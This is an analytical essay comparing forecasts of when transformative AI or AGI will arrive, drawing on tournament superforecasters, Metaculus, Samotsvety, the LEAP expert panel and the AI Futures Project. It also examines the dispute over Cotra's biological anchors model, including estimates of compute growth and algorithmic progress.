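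| Direct Approach | Superforecasters | 38% | 2065 |

Each model's date moves by about 30 to 40 years when its developers' inputs are replaced with the superforecasters', even though the milestone is the same. The inputs are not perfectly comparable. For example, the superforecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay a half or a third of that price.

Some of the disagreement was about how much training runs already cost. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Two months later, the superforecasters' final median for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. The superforecasters also had less information, because Epoch AI's default growth rates came partly from research published after the tournament closed.

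They would not have accepted the model's output as their own view. With their inputs, biological anchors gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in the follow-up survey they gave it only 3.8%. Some of this second gap must come from disbelief in Cotra's compute requirement, and some from the definition, because the survey defined transformative AI by measured growth above 15%.

### Similar tests, different forecasters

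We can also compare the tournament's forecasts with Metaculus forecasts from the same day, 31 October 2022. The Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak AGI question and 2040 for the strong one. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* classes the tournament's "advanced AI" as harder than the weak list and easier than the strong one. If the tournament and Metaculus forecasters had held the same beliefs, the tournament medians should have fallen between 2028 and 2040, but they were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

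The ordering is not exact, because the tournament question includes Montezuma's Revenge and the strong list doesn't. But the game can't explain much of the gap. It is also on the weak list, and Metaculus forecasters expected some system to pass that whole list by 2028, so they probably wouldn't have added twenty years to the strong date for it. The tournament question also leaves out the car, which should have made its date earlier.

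It is also possible that nobody will bother to run the tests, but that applies to Metaculus as well. Most of the twenty-year gap between the strong AGI median and the superforecasters' date must therefore come from who the forecasters were and how the organisers collected their answers.

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which puts the median at about 2042. Its definition required an AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. That is probably a harder conversation test than the tournament's, yet Samotsvety's date is 18 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough because Samotsvety's definition had no Atari game and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

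Over months of discussion in the tournament, the standard deviation of forecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts. If people had disagreed mainly because they read the question differently, discussing the same text should have brought their dates closer together. But there were only nine AI experts, so one or two of them could have produced the increase.

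### The expert panel and the models in 2026

The gap is larger between the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and the newest models. LEAP's definition of AGI is close to what biological anchors actually forecasts, a model that can do a remote worker's job. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts put AGI at about 2057, after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

The AI Futures Project's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about thirty years earlier than the LEAP panel's, although the Project uses a stricter definition, which compares AI with top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. That difference alone should make the Project's date later. LEAP's requirements for a product on sale and a majority vote might explain a few years of the gap, as might the Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, but these factors can't plausibly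 explain all thirty.

The Project's forecast is also six months newer, and its members changed their dates considerably in that time. But in August, Kokotajlo already gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so the gap was probably well over twenty years before the November update.

The panel's short-term forecasts seem too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what length of coding task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in under half a year, long before the experts' median of 2030.

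This doesn't show that the panel is wrong about AGI, because someone may underestimate progress on software and still be right that other professions are much harder to automate. The panel's forecast of AI's overall impact suggests that many members think other professions are harder. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least as large as that of agriculture or another "technology of the millennium". Their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% if AGI arrives this century, times the 80% chance that it does). The difference is approximate because it compares an average with a figure based on medians. Still, some panellists seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short in at least one of the occupations LEAP's definition covers, and for them the definition does delay the date.

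### The dispute over biological anchors

Matthew Barnett, who helped to develop the Direct Approach, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 December 2025 that the biological anchors forecast of 2050 might still turn out to be right if the growth definition explains why it was so late. He was replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and longstanding critic of biological anchors, complained that Open Philanthropy let a median of 30 years guide its funding.

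Barnett quoted Cotra's full definition, which includes a tenfold acceleration in growth. He thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable under that definition, and that events had not falsified the report's timelines. His own median was around 2045.

In another reply to Yudkowsky, Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The earliest and latest are 55 years apart, although Ord doesn't say how precisely the exercise defined AGI.

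Seven weeks after Barnett's comment, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a review that explained the late date differently. Alexander treats 2050 as a forecast of AGI, considers it no longer plausible, and doesn't discuss the growth definition. He says the date was too late because effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected.

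Algorithms were the largest part of the error. They became three times as efficient each year, against an expected factor of about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall:

$$\frac{\log(3/1.3)}{\log(10.7/3.6)} \approx 0.77.$$

Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. Later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Image recognition, the task in Cotra's main source, had become easy and had little room left for improvement, while work on the most advanced AI still had plenty. The superforecasters had expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but even their doubling time of 1.6 years is only about a 1.5-fold gain a year.

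The table shows how much this error matters when the milestone stays the same. It starts from Alexander's round figure of $10^{23}$ operations for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes constant growth.

| Requirement in biological anchors | Operations | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain growing up | $10^{28}$ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 2036 | 2029 |
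| Medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 2045 | 2034 |

Cotra's median was later than the dates in the slower column partly because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to even larger requirements. Still, the faster growth alone brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years.

Alexander also cites a recalculation of Davidson's model by John Crox, which moved the date of AGI to about 2030. This supports his explanation less than it appears to, because Crox changed two things. Newer figures for compute growth and algorithmic progress moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from a much lower compute requirement, which Crox based on a rough guess that 2024 AI could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

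The most serious response to the review also concerns the compute requirement. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

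This is a problem because the model sets the compute requirement for 2020 and then lowers it each year as algorithms improve. At Cotra's 1.3-fold annual rate, moving the starting year by two decades changes the requirement by 2.3 orders of magnitude. At the observed threefold rate, the change is 9.5 orders of magnitude, more than the difference between the short and long horizons. So correcting the rate of progress, as Alexander does, makes the uncertainty about the starting point matter much more. Alexander found the objection interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

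The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. If algorithms had improved 16-fold every year since 2020 while raw compute grew 3.6-fold, effective compute would have passed the medium-horizon requirement in mid-2026. Catch-up progress may be a poor guide to the most advanced systems, or that requirement may have been too low. It is also possible, though it seems less likely, that transformative software already exists and firms have not yet put it to full use.

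Yudkowsky's older criticism was that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. He counts one recent change, that developers began letting models reason for longer before answering, but considers it too small to explain the error. Biological anchors has no input for this kind of improvement, so it is hard to say how much of the recent progress it should have predicted.

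Barnett is right that the growth forecast is untested. The world economy isn't growing at anything like 20% a year, and 2050 is 24 years away. But the tenfold acceleration wasn't an input to the model, so the definition doesn't justify the numbers that produced the date. With the observed growth in compute, the same model would give a much earlier date for transformative AI under the same definition. Barnett must have other reasons for choosing 2045, perhaps a belief that economic growth will be slow to follow capable AI, but his comment doesn't give them.

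It isn't clear that Barnett and Alexander disagree, because Barnett gave no date for AGI in his comment. If he expected AGI around 2030, the different definitions would explain all fifteen years between then and his date for transformative AI, but they would explain only five of those years if he expected AGI in 2040.

Alexander's growth figures measure what developers could afford up to about 2025, so they can't show how much compute is enough. The next few years will test that better. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will pass the medium-horizon requirement in about 2031 and the long-horizon one in about 2034. If no software that could speed up growth tenfold exists by then, Cotra's requirements were probably too low. Barnett's date would then look better than Alexander's, but because the compute estimate was wrong, not because of the definition.
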